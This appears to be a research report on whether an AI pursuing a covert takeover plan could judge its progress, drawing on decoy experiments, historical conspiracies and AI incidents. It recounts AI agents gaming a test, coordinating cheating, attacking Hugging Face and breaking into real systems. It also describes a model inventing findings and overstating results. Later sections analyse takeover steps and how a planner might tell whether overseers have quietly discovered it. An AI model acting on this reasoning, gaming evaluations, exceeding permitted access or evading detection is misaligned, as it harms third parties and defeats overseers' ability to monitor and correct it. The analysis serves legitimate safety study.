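Testers who faced decoys without warning tended to draw the wrong conclusions from their failures. This group received about 3,000 failure messages from one common type of attack, compared with about 1,100 in each of the other groups. The difference was not statistically significant, but it fits earlier pilot studies, in which people repeated failed attempts and blamed their tools or their own skill. This was also the only group in which as many testers called the network secure as called it insecure.

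Suspicion also caused errors. Some testers who were warned but faced no decoys blamed their difficulties on deception that wasn't there. The only tester who correctly identified any decoys also mistook several real machines for fakes. That tester wrote, "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot" (a computer set up as a trap).

For a covert plan, the alerts may matter more than the lost time. Every tester who faced decoys set off at least one alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. No defenders were watching, so the alerts had no consequences, but in a real attack they could have revealed the intruder before any step had succeeded.

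The experiment has several weaknesses. The testers had one day with each set-up, although more than half said such a job normally takes a week or longer. They faced no punishment for being noticed, so they may have been less careful than real attackers. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues also made many comparisons and left out most of those that found no significant difference, so any single result that only just reached significance is weak evidence. The effects on progress are more convincing because several measures show them.

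### From human testers to AI

The study tested no AI agents, and some of its results may apply only to people. The researchers attribute the testers' behaviour partly to frustration and to known human biases, such as reading unclear evidence as support for existing beliefs. An AI might not share these, and it could also inspect many machines quickly and notice small differences. The decoys in the study were also simpler than many commercial ones.

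Other effects depend less on psychology. Half the machines were decoys, and 52% of the commands that named a machine's address named a decoy's, about what random choice would produce. Any attacker that can't tell decoys from real machines will waste effort similarly. It will also probably set off an alert early, since an attacker that picks three machines at random has only a 12% chance of avoiding every decoy. An AI could avoid these problems only if it had better information than the testers or needed to touch very few machines.

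The AI agents in the other experiments made some similar mistakes. MiMo-V2.6-Pro repeated an action that the game kept rejecting, and Claude Opus 5.5 blamed the market for losses that its own shortfalls had caused. These are only resemblances, but they suggest that an agent can misread a failure without having human emotions. An opponent could also give an AI false reports of success, as armies have done to enemy commanders, but none of these experiments tested that.

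### Why the results differ

Programs excel at games with hidden pieces, while frontier models do worse than a simple rule in a business with full sales records. One likely reason is that the game programs knew better what their observations meant. Obscuro could work out from the rules of chess exactly which positions were consistent with what it saw. The models in SMB Bench had to discover that short deliveries led to smaller orders, and the testers who were not warned assumed that every machine on the network was real.

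Practice is another possible explanation. The game programs were specialists, while the language models were new to the wholesale business. Gains from training on SMB Bench were uncertain, but the training was only four rounds of updates using 64 practice runs. A model that could practice on millions of quarters might well beat the fixed rule. So these results can't show whether today's models are bad at delayed effects in general or only at unfamiliar ones.

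The experiments also differ on whether expecting trouble helps. The scripted expert benefited from precautions it took before it had any evidence of trouble, while testers who were warned of possible deception did no better than those who weren't. The expert had a remedy for a specific danger, but the testers didn't learn from the warning what the deception was or how to avoid it. A planner that suspects false feedback may therefore gain little until it can identify which reports to doubt.

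Error messages were more useful in the survival game than on the network with decoys. The game's messages gave the reason an action was rejected, such as unsuitable ground, whereas a decoy gave the tester no reason. Similarly, the software agents in TRAVERSE recovered best when tests could both expose a fault and confirm the repair.

The experiments suggest that a capable planner can cope with hidden or late information if it correctly models how its evidence is produced. Without such a model, it can do badly even when it has plenty of information. No experiment combined delay, a hidden opponent and falsified reports, and none ended the planner's attempt when somebody noticed it. A test closer to covert planning would give well-practised agents a goal that they had to conceal from opponents who could delay and falsify the reports the agents received.

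## What AI agents knew about their own progress in real incidents

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI spent several days on a large, unauthorised project. Investigators later read the agents' messages and private reasoning, which show what the agents could observe about their progress and how they interpreted it.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to obtain a secret string, called a flag, from a target program by exploiting a specified weakness. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. An estimated 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited through the specified weakness, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt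 (2026) examined the incident for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, and their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* gives the fullest account of the agents' reasoning.

### A correct answer the agents didn't trust

Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They had good evidence that the method worked, because one agent had extracted the real flag from its target and it matched the flag the method produced.

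But the agents believed that submitting these flags would fail, because they had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that a scorer would read the record of each run and disqualify any agent that had not used the specified weakness. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags.

The agents had succeeded but thought they had not, which is the opposite of a false success report. In the retry model, an agent that fails to notice a real success often only has to repeat a step. Repetition couldn't help here because each agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it never saw its score and couldn't tell the others whether it had passed. The false belief lasted through about three days of work by hundreds of agents because nothing they normally observed could contradict it.

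The agents didn't provide many independent opinions either, despite their number. About 95% of those in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and they passed the belief on to newcomers.

### Quick results on steps, none on the goal

The agents learned the results of technical steps almost immediately. They could tell whether login details worked by trying them, and when one agent reported a new form of access, others could reproduce it. After one such report early on July 11, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%.

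Wrong theories about things the agents could observe didn't last long. Many agents wanted to predict when their computing environments would restart. One theory was that memory shortages caused the restarts, until other agents reported restarts without any shortage. Another agent forecast a wave of restarts from very little evidence, and the others rejected its theory when the forecast failed. A later forecast did more damage, because agents rushed their plans in expectation of a wave that didn't come when predicted.

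But a successful step didn't show that the agents were any closer to passing the test. In one project, they tried to replace the test's target programs with easier ones. They built the replacements and put them where they thought the system would load them, which left only one step. The investigators never saw that step succeed. They think it plausible that the whole plan was based on a misunderstanding of how the system worked, in which case the earlier steps didn't help the agents pass.

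The attack on Hugging Face had the same weakness. The agents gained extensive access but found little that helped them deal with the scorer. An agent that coordinated much of the cheating research hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test. The agents it sent to look found no connection, and it then seemed to lose interest, although its record ends soon afterwards.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, whereas early accounts, including one by Fortune (2026), described the agents as looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or records of other attempts. About 60% were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or records. A language model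 made these classifications, and the investigators had no time to check them in detail.

If the classifications are roughly right, the lack of feedback about the final result was a major reason for the attack. It kept the agents from recognising that they already had what they needed, and it led them to harm an outside company. Poor feedback can therefore make an AI less likely to reach its goal but no less dangerous.

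### Runs given up for information

The agents tried to get the missing feedback by arranging for each agent's signal to reach the others after its own run had ended. The signal could not help the agent that sent it, and a mistake could make that agent fail its task.

The first signals were unreliable. Several agents set theirs off by accident and had to post corrections, and the few genuine signals mostly showed only that something had read the flag. Attempts on July 10 seem to have produced nothing. Early the next day, one volunteer, with technical help from about half a dozen others, revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

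The organisers also hoped to learn whether a volunteer passed or failed. A pass by an agent that had openly used a predicted flag would have disproved their belief about the second check. The organisers did not achieve most of these aims, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine how one late attempt turned out.

Other volunteers risked crashing their own runs to find out what would happen. One announced that it would try to force a restart, then went silent. Because it had announced the test, other agents could learn from its silence. Within about ten minutes, they had concluded that the loss was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

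In these probing actions, the planner gave up whole runs. At least one agent removed its signal minutes before submitting because it estimated that its experiment would help in less than 5% of cases and might carry more than a 20% risk of failing its own task. This is the comparison an agent should make under the theory of costly observation.

Recruiters looked for agents that had little working time left or considered themselves "poisoned", meaning that they had already seen a predicted flag and expected disqualification. These agents thought they had almost nothing to lose, but the second check didn't exist, so they could still have passed. The investigators' reconstruction of one message suggests that an agent was asked to submit a deliberately wrong answer because the information would help hundreds of others. The agent seemed to agree, but the investigators weren't certain that it went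 through with it.

An AI that can run many copies of itself may therefore be able to get information that a single agent could not. This supports the pessimist's view that a capable planner would find ways around missing feedback. In a covert plan, though, each lost copy might also leave evidence, and the OpenAI agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people. Although they could run many experiments, they also spent much of their effort investigating a check that did not exist.

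After one of the agents accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action, some began signing their messages so that others could verify the sender. Nineteen agents had sent 429 signed messages by the end of July 13. At least one recipient acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Losing access without knowing why

At about 01:30 on July 12, many of the agents stopped at the same time, including the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators think an outside process probably ended their runs, but don't know why. These agents probably never submitted their answers, so nobody knows whether their final approaches would have worked.

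Having discovered the intrusion, Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13. One recognised that its login details were no longer valid and told the others that this line of work could not continue. Another received an error message and mistook it for a temporary step failure. It decided that heavy use had probably overwhelmed the service and waited for it to recover.

OpenAI staff had partly discovered an earlier group of agents without stopping them. According to OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop, so the agents kept working without an interruption that could have shown them they had been noticed. OpenAI took the affected system offline on July 5, after the agents' activity had caused an outage. After the attack on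 Hugging Face, OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19 and linked it to the attack the next day. Most of the attackers had stopped running about a week earlier.

### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They agreed on seven questions with the company. OpenAI set the period they studied and could remove non-public information from their report. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that wanting to keep companies willing to invite investigators affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions.

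The investigators had about 1,300 records of individual runs, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text). They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

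The main facts about feedback are better supported than the figures on motives. Many messages and pieces of reasoning mention the second check, and the investigators say OpenAI didn't run it. Anecdotes about particular agents are less certain because the investigators could not read every record closely.

### False claims of success in an espionage campaign

The ExploitGym agents doubted a method that worked, but in an earlier case a model claimed successes it had not had. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believes was Chinese state-sponsored used Claude against roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

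Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It claimed to have obtained login details that turned out not to work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check every result it claimed, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

People also approved the main transitions, such as moving from gathering information to breaking in. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the review took five to twenty minutes. These figures suggest that checking can take far less time than the work, but Anthropic does not say how many false claims the reviewers caught or missed.

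Some false claims are much easier to check than others. A person can test a password in seconds, but may need to know a subject well to judge whether a document is secret or valuable. An AI working without human helpers would have to do both kinds of checks itself.

The report gives no rate of false claims, so it can't be used to set f in the retry model. Anthropic could see only how the group used Claude, and the operators had misled Claude about the purpose of the work. A model pursuing its own goal might check its results more carefully.

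Outside experts disagreed about how independently Claude had worked. One expert in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* found it plausible that people had needed to correct invented findings. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, thought the campaign looked more like a hybrid, in which an AI coordinated work under human direction. If she is right, the case provides less evidence about how an AI would manage a long plan alone.

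### Incidents that nobody had noticed

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error left them connected.

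The models could see that individual steps were working but often misunderstood what they had reached. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real and continued anyway, in two cases after reasoning that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 recognised early that its planned action would be a real attack if it were on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it wasn't. It never reconsidered, even when its actions drew responses from real automated systems, which it took for scripted parts of the test. An internal research model also began by assuming that everything was simulated, but stopped when it found evidence that its target was unconnected to the exercise.

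The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found all three in July. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by then had noticed anything. Discovery can therefore come months after an agent has finished, too late to affect its actions.

None of the agents in these cases was attempting a takeover. The OpenAI agents were trying to pass a test, and Claude was doing assigned work. The cases are also known only because somebody noticed the activity or searched old records. An AI that judged its progress accurately and stayed hidden would be missing from this evidence, as would one that misjudged its progress and failed before anyone noticed. The incidents show that capable agents can seriously misjudge their own progress, but not how common such errors are.

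## Human conspiracies and remote missions that learned of failure early, late or never

The AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 mostly lasted hours or days, and none of the agents was trying to seize power. Human history has better records of long plans with high stakes. In July 1944, German officers tried to kill Adolf Hitler and take over the government. From 1942 to 1944, German intelligence used captured radio operators in the occupied Netherlands to deceive London, in an operation called the Englandspiel ("England game"). In August 1953, American and British intelligence services and their Iranian allies failed to remove Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, then succeeded a few days later. In November 1982, engineers sent a software update to NASA's Viking 1 lander on Mars and never heard from the lander again.

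| Case | What the planners believed | What was true | How long the gap lasted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July plot | Berlin was unsure what had happened | Hitler had survived | Over three hours before the main orders | The coup collapsed that night |
| Englandspiel | Their radio operators were free | The Germans controlled the radios | About two years | Dozens of agents died |
| Iran, 1953 | The prime minister would fall overnight | He had been warned | Hours | A second attempt succeeded |
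| Viking 1 | The update changed only the battery charging | It also overwrote the antenna's pointing data | A week to find the cause | Permanent loss of contact |

### An ambiguous message on 20 July 1944

The conspirators planned to kill Hitler at his headquarters in East Prussia and then take control from Berlin using Valkyrie, an official plan for putting down domestic unrest. Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg had to both plant the bomb and lead the coup, because he could get into Hitler's meetings and the others in Berlin lacked the drive and authority to lead without him. After planting the bomb, he had to travel some 500 kilometres back to Berlin, which left the coup without its leader when it needed him.

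According to the historian Peter Hoffmann's *Warum misslang das Attentat vom 20. Juli 1944?* (1984), General Erich Fellgiebel, whose task was to inform the plotters in Berlin, reported straight after the explosion that something terrible had happened and that the Führer was alive. The plotters still couldn't tell whether Stauffenberg was dead, under arrest or on his way back, or whether the bomb had gone off early, and they had no known plan for what to do if Hitler survived. This differs from the common explanation that they lost hours because they didn't know whether Hitler was dead. According to HistoryNet, no call got through until 3 p.m., and that call brought only news of an explosion, but Hoffmann's account deserves more weight because he spent decades reconstructing the events from primary sources.

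The bomb exploded at 12.42 p.m., according to Jander's *Coup by Teleprinter* (2019). The German Resistance Memorial Center's *The Attempted Coup of July 20, 1944* puts the start of Valkyrie at about 4 p.m. Most regional military commands received the plotters' orders late, at the same time as contrary orders from Hitler's headquarters.

Five days earlier, on 15 July, the plotters had begun to mobilise troops before they knew whether Stauffenberg had set off the bomb. He hadn't, and they had to withdraw the orders. General Friedrich Fromm, who commanded the reserve army and knew of the conspiracy but had not joined it, saw what they had done and disapproved. They felt unable to take that risk again, so on 20 July they waited for a report.

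Stauffenberg had also lost time on 15 July by asking for guidance. He telephoned Berlin to ask whether to go ahead even though Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, was absent. The generals couldn't decide. About 15 minutes passed before he and a colleague agreed to go ahead anyway, and by the time he returned, Hitler's meeting was ending.

Hoffmann argues that on 20 July the plotters had little to lose by acting as if the attack had succeeded, since they could no longer hide the conspiracy. Most of what they might have learned by waiting would also have pointed to acting at once. This is true of the conspiracy as a whole, but an individual officer who had not yet signed an order might still hope to escape notice, and an unclear message gave him an excuse to wait.

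The delay was only one of the coup's several weaknesses, and prompt orders might not have saved it. Hoffmann thinks it could not succeed while Hitler lived, partly because of the personalities of the men in Berlin. HistoryNet argues that it would have failed even if he had died, since loyal commanders would have rallied to his deputies. The historian Wolfgang Benz, quoted by DW, mainly blames the absence of famous generals such as Erwin Rommel.

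Stauffenberg kept telling military commands that Hitler was dead until 9.05 p.m., even after the radio had reported that Hitler was alive. Stauffenberg may have been bluffing by then. He and three others were shot that night, and Jander estimates that 600 to 800 people were eventually arrested and almost 200 executed.

### Captured radios in the Netherlands

Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE), which organised sabotage in occupied Europe, began parachuting agents into the Netherlands in 1941. According to The Independent, the Germans captured Hubert Lauwers, a radio operator, early in March 1942 and forced him to transmit to London. His messages lacked the correct security check, a deliberate error that proved an operator was free, so he expected London to realise that something was wrong. London missed the warning and told him to receive another agent. The Germans captured that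 agent on arrival on 27 March, then used the same method to catch many more.

One missing check was weak evidence of capture, since radio messages often arrived with errors, but repeated omissions should soon have made London suspicious. Suppose, for illustration, that London put the chance of an operator's capture at 5%, that 10% of messages from free operators lacked the check by accident, and that 90% of messages from captured operators lacked it. One missing check would raise the chance of capture to 32%, two would raise it to 81%, and three to 97%. This assumes that accidental omissions are independent. If London believed that a particular operator always forgot his check, it would learn very little from further omissions.

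TracesOfWar's *England game* describes an earlier case in which MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, read the same kind of warning correctly and broke off contact when a captured agent left out his security check. Hugh van der Mandele, who has written on the Englandspiel, suggests that psychologists would diagnose SOE's failure as "tunnel vision", and notes that its Dutch section was not the only one to miss signs of captured radios. He also counts the Dutch network among the few successes SOE could point to before March 1943, which gave its staff a reason to believe in the network.

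The Germans could also discredit true reports. Two captured agents escaped in 1943, reached Switzerland and described the deception, but the Germans used the radios to tell London that the two men were now working for Germany. The deception formally ended on 1 April 1944, when the Germans sent London an uncoded message, according to englandspiel.eu.

Hansard's *Captured British Agents Mauthausen* records a 1953 question in the British parliament about the deaths of 47 agents at the Mauthausen concentration camp. Counts of the victims vary depending on who is considered an Englandspiel agent. False reports made SOE's new attempts worse than useless, as in the retry model, because each one also delivered more people to the enemy. The reports continued to do harm after London knew they were false, because British officials then distrusted even the genuine Dutch resistance.

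### An open failure in Tehran

The plotters in Iran had much better feedback. On the night of 15 August 1953, Colonel Nematollah Nassiri went to deliver the Shah's decree dismissing Mosaddegh. Mosaddegh had been warned, and his guards arrested Nassiri. By the next morning the government had announced on the radio that it had defeated a coup, and the Shah had fled the country.

Everyone on the plotters' side could see that this had failed. On 18 August, CIA headquarters concluded that the operation had failed and told its officers in Tehran to stop. But the officers had already begun to change the plan. They and their Iranian allies publicised the decree, so that Mosaddegh appeared to be the one defying lawful authority. On 19 August, crowds and army units turned against him, and General Fazlollah Zahedi, whom the Shah had named to replace him, took power.

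This plan survived discovery because the plotters could carry out the rest of it without secrecy. The decree was more useful to them printed in the newspapers than carried by Nassiri. Their main people were also still free, including Zahedi, who was in hiding. An AI that needed secrecy at every step could not recover in this way.

The open failure may also have misled Mosaddegh's government. It had accurate news that the first attempt had failed, but it concluded too readily that the worst danger had passed. On 18 August it ordered the security forces to clear the streets of demonstrators, many of whom opposed the Shah.

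Historians still disagree about how much the CIA contributed to the events of 19 August and how much was due to Iranian officers, clerics and politicians with aims of their own. If Iranians acting independently were mainly responsible, the success was partly luck and is weaker evidence for the value of replanning. Either way, the plotters could not have used the next three days without a quick and unmistakable report of failure.

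### The Viking 1 lander's last update

*Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (Mudgway, 1983) gives a detailed log of how NASA lost the Viking 1 lander. One of the lander's two radio receivers had failed. The other was permanently connected to the main antenna, so communication in both directions depended on a stored program that kept this antenna pointed at Earth.

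The engineers had also prepared for the loss of the second receiver. In January 1982 they sent a program that would make the lander transmit by itself if it heard nothing from Earth for about eight weeks. This protected against a dead receiver, but the lander would still transmit through the same antenna.

Meanwhile the batteries were deteriorating. Experts reviewed them in August 1982 and recommended a new way of charging them, and on 19 November the engineers sent instructions based on that advice. By mistake, the instructions went into the part of the computer's memory that held the antenna's pointing data. (NASA dates the faulty command to 11 November, as does Yudkowsky, but Mudgway's log covers the events day by day. Yudkowsky also writes that the antenna stopped pointing at the orbiter, which the engineers had switched off in 1980.)

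The lander should have replied that day, so the engineers learned at once that something was wrong, but they didn't know what. They first suspected a switch that activates when battery voltage is low, and on 23 November they sent commands to reset it and increase charging. By 26 November they had discovered the overwritten pointing data.

The lander's silence also hid their mistakes during the rescue. On 9 December they found that they had left a required sequence out of three sets of commands, so none of the three could have worked. If the lander had been replying, they would have discovered the first mistake immediately, but its silence was the same whether the command was wrong, the antenna was pointing elsewhere or the computer was off.

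By February 1983 the engineers had new software that could send 30 commands every 20 minutes. They tried spare transmitter parts and drove the antenna to its limits to try to realign it. In April, JPL announced in *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) that the engineers would probably never restore contact, although they planned to listen once more in May.

The update was meant to extend the lander's life, but it also left NASA with no way to undo it. NASA had expected the lander to keep working until 1994, though it might have stopped much earlier anyway, because three of its four batteries were already failing and it had far outlived its original 90-day mission.

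### Does a means of correction stop a plan from being one-shot?

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky draws a general lesson from Viking 1, comparing a means of correction to an aeroplane's wings, which hold it up without making it weightless. Being able to send updates helped the engineers with many possible faults, but they could not reach the lander to repair a fault in the update system itself. He also warns against assuming that a project allows several attempts because its parts do. A shoe company can redesign its shoes many times but has only one chance to survive as a business.

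He means people's efforts to align AI, so applying the argument to an AI's own covert plan is an inference, but a reasonable one. An AI's ability to replan is also a means of correction, and it requires that the AI be running, receive reports and be able to act on them. If a failed step leads people to shut the AI down, it loses all three at once. A pessimist who says that the AI would replan still has to explain why the failure wouldn't also remove its ability to do so.

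The inference has limits. In Iran, the first attempt failed in public but left the plotters' means of correction largely intact. The German conspirators also recovered from several failures before 20 July. Would-be assassins had to abandon attempts in 1943 and early 1944, and Stauffenberg went to Hitler's headquarters three times in July 1944 without setting off the bomb. None of these failures led to a discovery that ended the conspiracy, so the plotters tried again. Recovery depends on whether a failure also destroys the means of correction. A failed step often leaves them intact, but discovery is more likely to destroy them, especially if the people who discover the plan can also switch off the planner.

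An AI might have more ways to recover than Viking 1 did. If copies of it were running where its developers could not reach them, shutting down one copy would not end the plan. But Viking 1 also had a backup, a second receiver, which did not help because the mistake affected the antenna both receivers shared. Copies of an AI might similarly share a mistaken belief, as the ExploitGym agents did about the scorer.

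Having only one attempt also doesn't make failure likely. In Yudkowsky's example of the fall of France, Germany too was taking a gamble that it might not have been able to repeat, and it won. The argument therefore gives a reason to doubt that an AI could recover from a serious failure, but it gives no estimate of how probable that failure is. A planner with a simple enough plan may never need to recover.

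### Human limits and control of the signal

A capable AI would escape some of these difficulties. Stauffenberg could not lead a coup while he was travelling, but an AI with several copies could carry out one step while directing the next. In the Viking lander's last years, its controllers had to load each command by hand, which took two minutes, and could contact the lander only about once a week. New software solved part of this problem within months of the loss of contact. An AI might also have no career or reputation tied to a network of agents, and might simply count the missing security checks. This last advantage is less certain because today's AI agents often ignore contrary evidence in their own records.

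Other delays in Berlin would have remained, because regional commanders had to decide whose orders to believe while Hitler's headquarters was also sending them orders. An AI whose plan relied on people would have to wait for them to decide, and its opponents could be talking to them too. Thinking faster would help it choose what to tell them but would not make them respond sooner.

Speed would have helped SOE even less. The Germans held its operators and wrote their messages, so more messages from the same radios could not prove that the operators were free. London needed a source that the Germans didn't control, and had to trust it over the radios. General suspicion might not have been enough, because London had to know which reports to doubt. In the Tularosa experiment, testers who were warned of deception still set off decoy alerts.

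But the Germans never fully controlled what reached London. Messages with missing security checks got through, and so did the two escaped agents. A more careful reader could have discovered the deception much earlier, so human error accounts for part of the two-year gap. An AI that read its evidence better than SOE did would be harder to fool with a deception that let this much evidence through. But its developers might control its information more tightly than the Germans controlled London's, because they could alter the systems that deliver every report it receives.

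Viking 1's controllers lost their feedback without any opponent interfering, because everything they sent and received had to pass through one antenna. Greater intelligence on the ground would have helped most before they sent the update. An AI acting through a single distant machine or intermediary would be in a similar position.

### Cases missing from the record

The reasons these four cases are famous also make them a poor sample. Operations that succeeded and stayed secret are missing, as they are from Grimes's data on conspiracies, which makes covert plans look more fragile than they are. Plans that failed quietly are mostly missing too, which makes covert plans look less fragile. Some of the abandoned attempts on Hitler's life might never have become known if a later attempt had not led to an investigation and, after the war, to decades of research.

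Remote repair also helped to keep the Viking 1 lander working for years, although it would seem hopeless to someone who looked only at the final update. Controllers reconditioned the lander's batteries from Earth, with some temporary success. Between August 1980 and October 1982, NASA's tracking stations collected good data in 65 of the 72 sessions with Viking 1 that Mudgway lists.

Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. A missing security check seems an obvious sign of capture to a reader who knows that the Germans had caught the operator, but SOE's staff saw it among many garbled messages. If they had cut off every operator who made a mistake, they would have abandoned agents who were still free. A fair test of how well missing checks indicated capture would need all the messages that lacked them, including those from operators who had only been careless.

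## Which steps of a takeover would give fast and clear feedback

An AI's takeover plan would probably include some steps that give fast, clear feedback and others that don't. Human covert operations have varied in the same way. The plotters in Tehran knew by morning that their first attempt had failed, but SOE took about two years to learn that the Germans controlled its radios.

Nobody has watched an AI attempt a takeover, so the evidence about its steps consists of scenarios and expert judgement. *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of how superintelligence might arrive, was written by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and was scrapped and restarted many times until the story seemed plausible. It describes only one of many possible futures. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of such a catastrophe. The AI pioneer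 Geoffrey Hinton puts them at 10% to 20% but calls any such figure a wild guess, and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts them at 99.99%.

Experts agree more about what today's AI systems lack. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that these systems can't yet cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

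### Seven kinds of step

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, lists seven warning signs. They include manipulating people and acquiring resources without permission, which covers gaining access to restricted systems and recruiting human help. Other accounts add control of physical systems and AI that helps build its own successors.

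The table groups these steps into broad kinds. Ratings marked with an asterisk are the author's own judgement. The others are based on the incidents and experiments already described, or on a source named below.

| Kind of step | When the outcome shows | How clear it is | Who controls the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining access to computer systems | Almost at once | Clear for access, unclear for its value | The system's owner* |
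| Acquiring money or computing power | Minutes to days* | Clear* | Banks and computing providers* |
| Persuading the public | Weeks to years* | Unclear* | Nobody fully* |
| Recruiting helpers | Days to months* | Unclear* | The helpers* |
| Laboratory and industrial work | Weeks to years* | Clear on site, less so from a distance* | Whoever runs the site* |
| Influencing how later AI systems are trained | Months* | Unclear | The developer* |
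| Staying undiscovered | Months late, or never | Very unclear | Those who discover the plan* |

The ExploitGym agents could test a login immediately, but they couldn't tell whether it brought them closer to passing. Acquiring money or computing power gives better feedback, because a planner can confirm it has them by using them. Even so, an investigator who has taken over an account can leave it open to watch how the planner uses it.

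Public opinion and individual helpers both give unclear signals. Opinion changes for many reasons at once, so a shift that follows a campaign might have happened anyway, although the behaviour of millions of people would be hard for an opponent to fake. A single helper can easily mislead the planner by agreeing to a task and then doing nothing or going to the police. False reports of success are most likely to fool a planner when one person or organisation supplies all its information about a step.

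Somebody standing beside the equipment could usually check the results of laboratory and industrial work. An AI would depend on workers, robots or sensors for this information, and the people who run the site could change what it receives.

An AI that tries to influence later AI systems can see the result only after developers have trained and deployed a new one. Even the developers may not know what the training taught. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) thinks it is very unclear whether a system that people penalise for bad behaviour would learn to behave well or to avoid only the behaviour that people would notice. An earlier AI could ask its successor what it had learned, but a successor with goals of its own might have a reason to mislead it.

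Most of the quick feedback comes from steps that happen inside computers, while feedback from steps that depend on people or physical processes is slower. The last column could change as AI spreads. Christiano thinks the most likely route to catastrophe begins in a world where AI systems already run factories and data centres and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. If the monitors shared the planner's aims, the planner would get honest reports while people got false ones. If they didn't, the planner would face inspectors that think as fast as it does. He notes that hopeful accounts of the future also rely on good AI restraining bad AI.

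### Whether silence means that nobody knows

People who discover a plan can hide the discovery, so silence doesn't prove that the plan is still secret. The plotters in Tehran learned this from Nassiri's arrest.

Silence should reassure the planner less if people who find the plan are likely to hide that they know. Suppose the planner thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody has found the plan. If people who had found it would show no sign 80% of the time, silence lowers that chance only to 17%. If they would show no sign just 10% of the time, silence lowers it to about 2%.

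Pessimists can reply that a discovery rarely stays hidden for long. Institutions leak, they react in ways that outsiders can see, and a capable AI might be watching them. A simple model shows what this reply needs. Each week, there is a chance h that people discover the plan and say nothing. Once they have, there is a chance l each week that they give themselves away. If l is larger than h, the chance that someone is quietly watching, given that the planner has seen no sign, settles in the long run at

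h / l

With h at 2% and l at 10%, this is 20%. If the people watching are more careful and l is only 4%, it is 50%. If l is smaller than h, it rises towards 100%. Even years of silence never bring it below h/l, because new hidden discoveries keep replacing those that would have been revealed.

The argument from leaks is weaker than it appears. At the rate Grimes assumed for human conspiracies, 1,000 people who knew of the plan would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of exposing it in any week. But Grimes chose a rate that favours secrecy and counted only public exposure. A planner might notice smaller signs much sooner.

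Visible reactions are probably more informative. A company that has found something alarming may restrict access, postpone a launch or call in outside investigators. But companies also do these things for ordinary reasons, and a planner that took every postponed launch as a sign of discovery would abandon plans that were still secret.

An AI with access to its developer's internal messages might see people organising a response. This could be the strongest reply to the argument about concealment, and it would apply especially to AI systems that companies use throughout their own work. But the people responding may expect the AI to be watching. If they hold the important discussions elsewhere and let it see only business as usual, its access becomes another source of false reports.

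Silence can also mean that people have noticed something without understanding it. OpenAI staff let the ExploitGym run continue after an alert. They weren't setting a trap, but a trap would have looked the same to the agents.

People may accept the risk of hiding what they have discovered about an AI if it would resist once it knew. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a company discovers that its most capable model, Agent-4, is misaligned and shuts it down. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores what might happen if Agent-4 fought back. An AI that had prepared for open conflict would lose less when people found it out, and people who suspected such preparations would have more reason to hide what they knew until they could act.

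### Favouring steps with quick results

A planner that understood these differences would choose steps with fast feedback wherever it could, but even one slow step would limit the benefit. With a 15-week deadline and immediate results, the imaginary five-step plan succeeds 99.9% of the time. If one step's result is instead delayed by five weeks, and each step must wait for the one before, the chance drops to 68%. There is time for only one attempt at the slow step, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from it.

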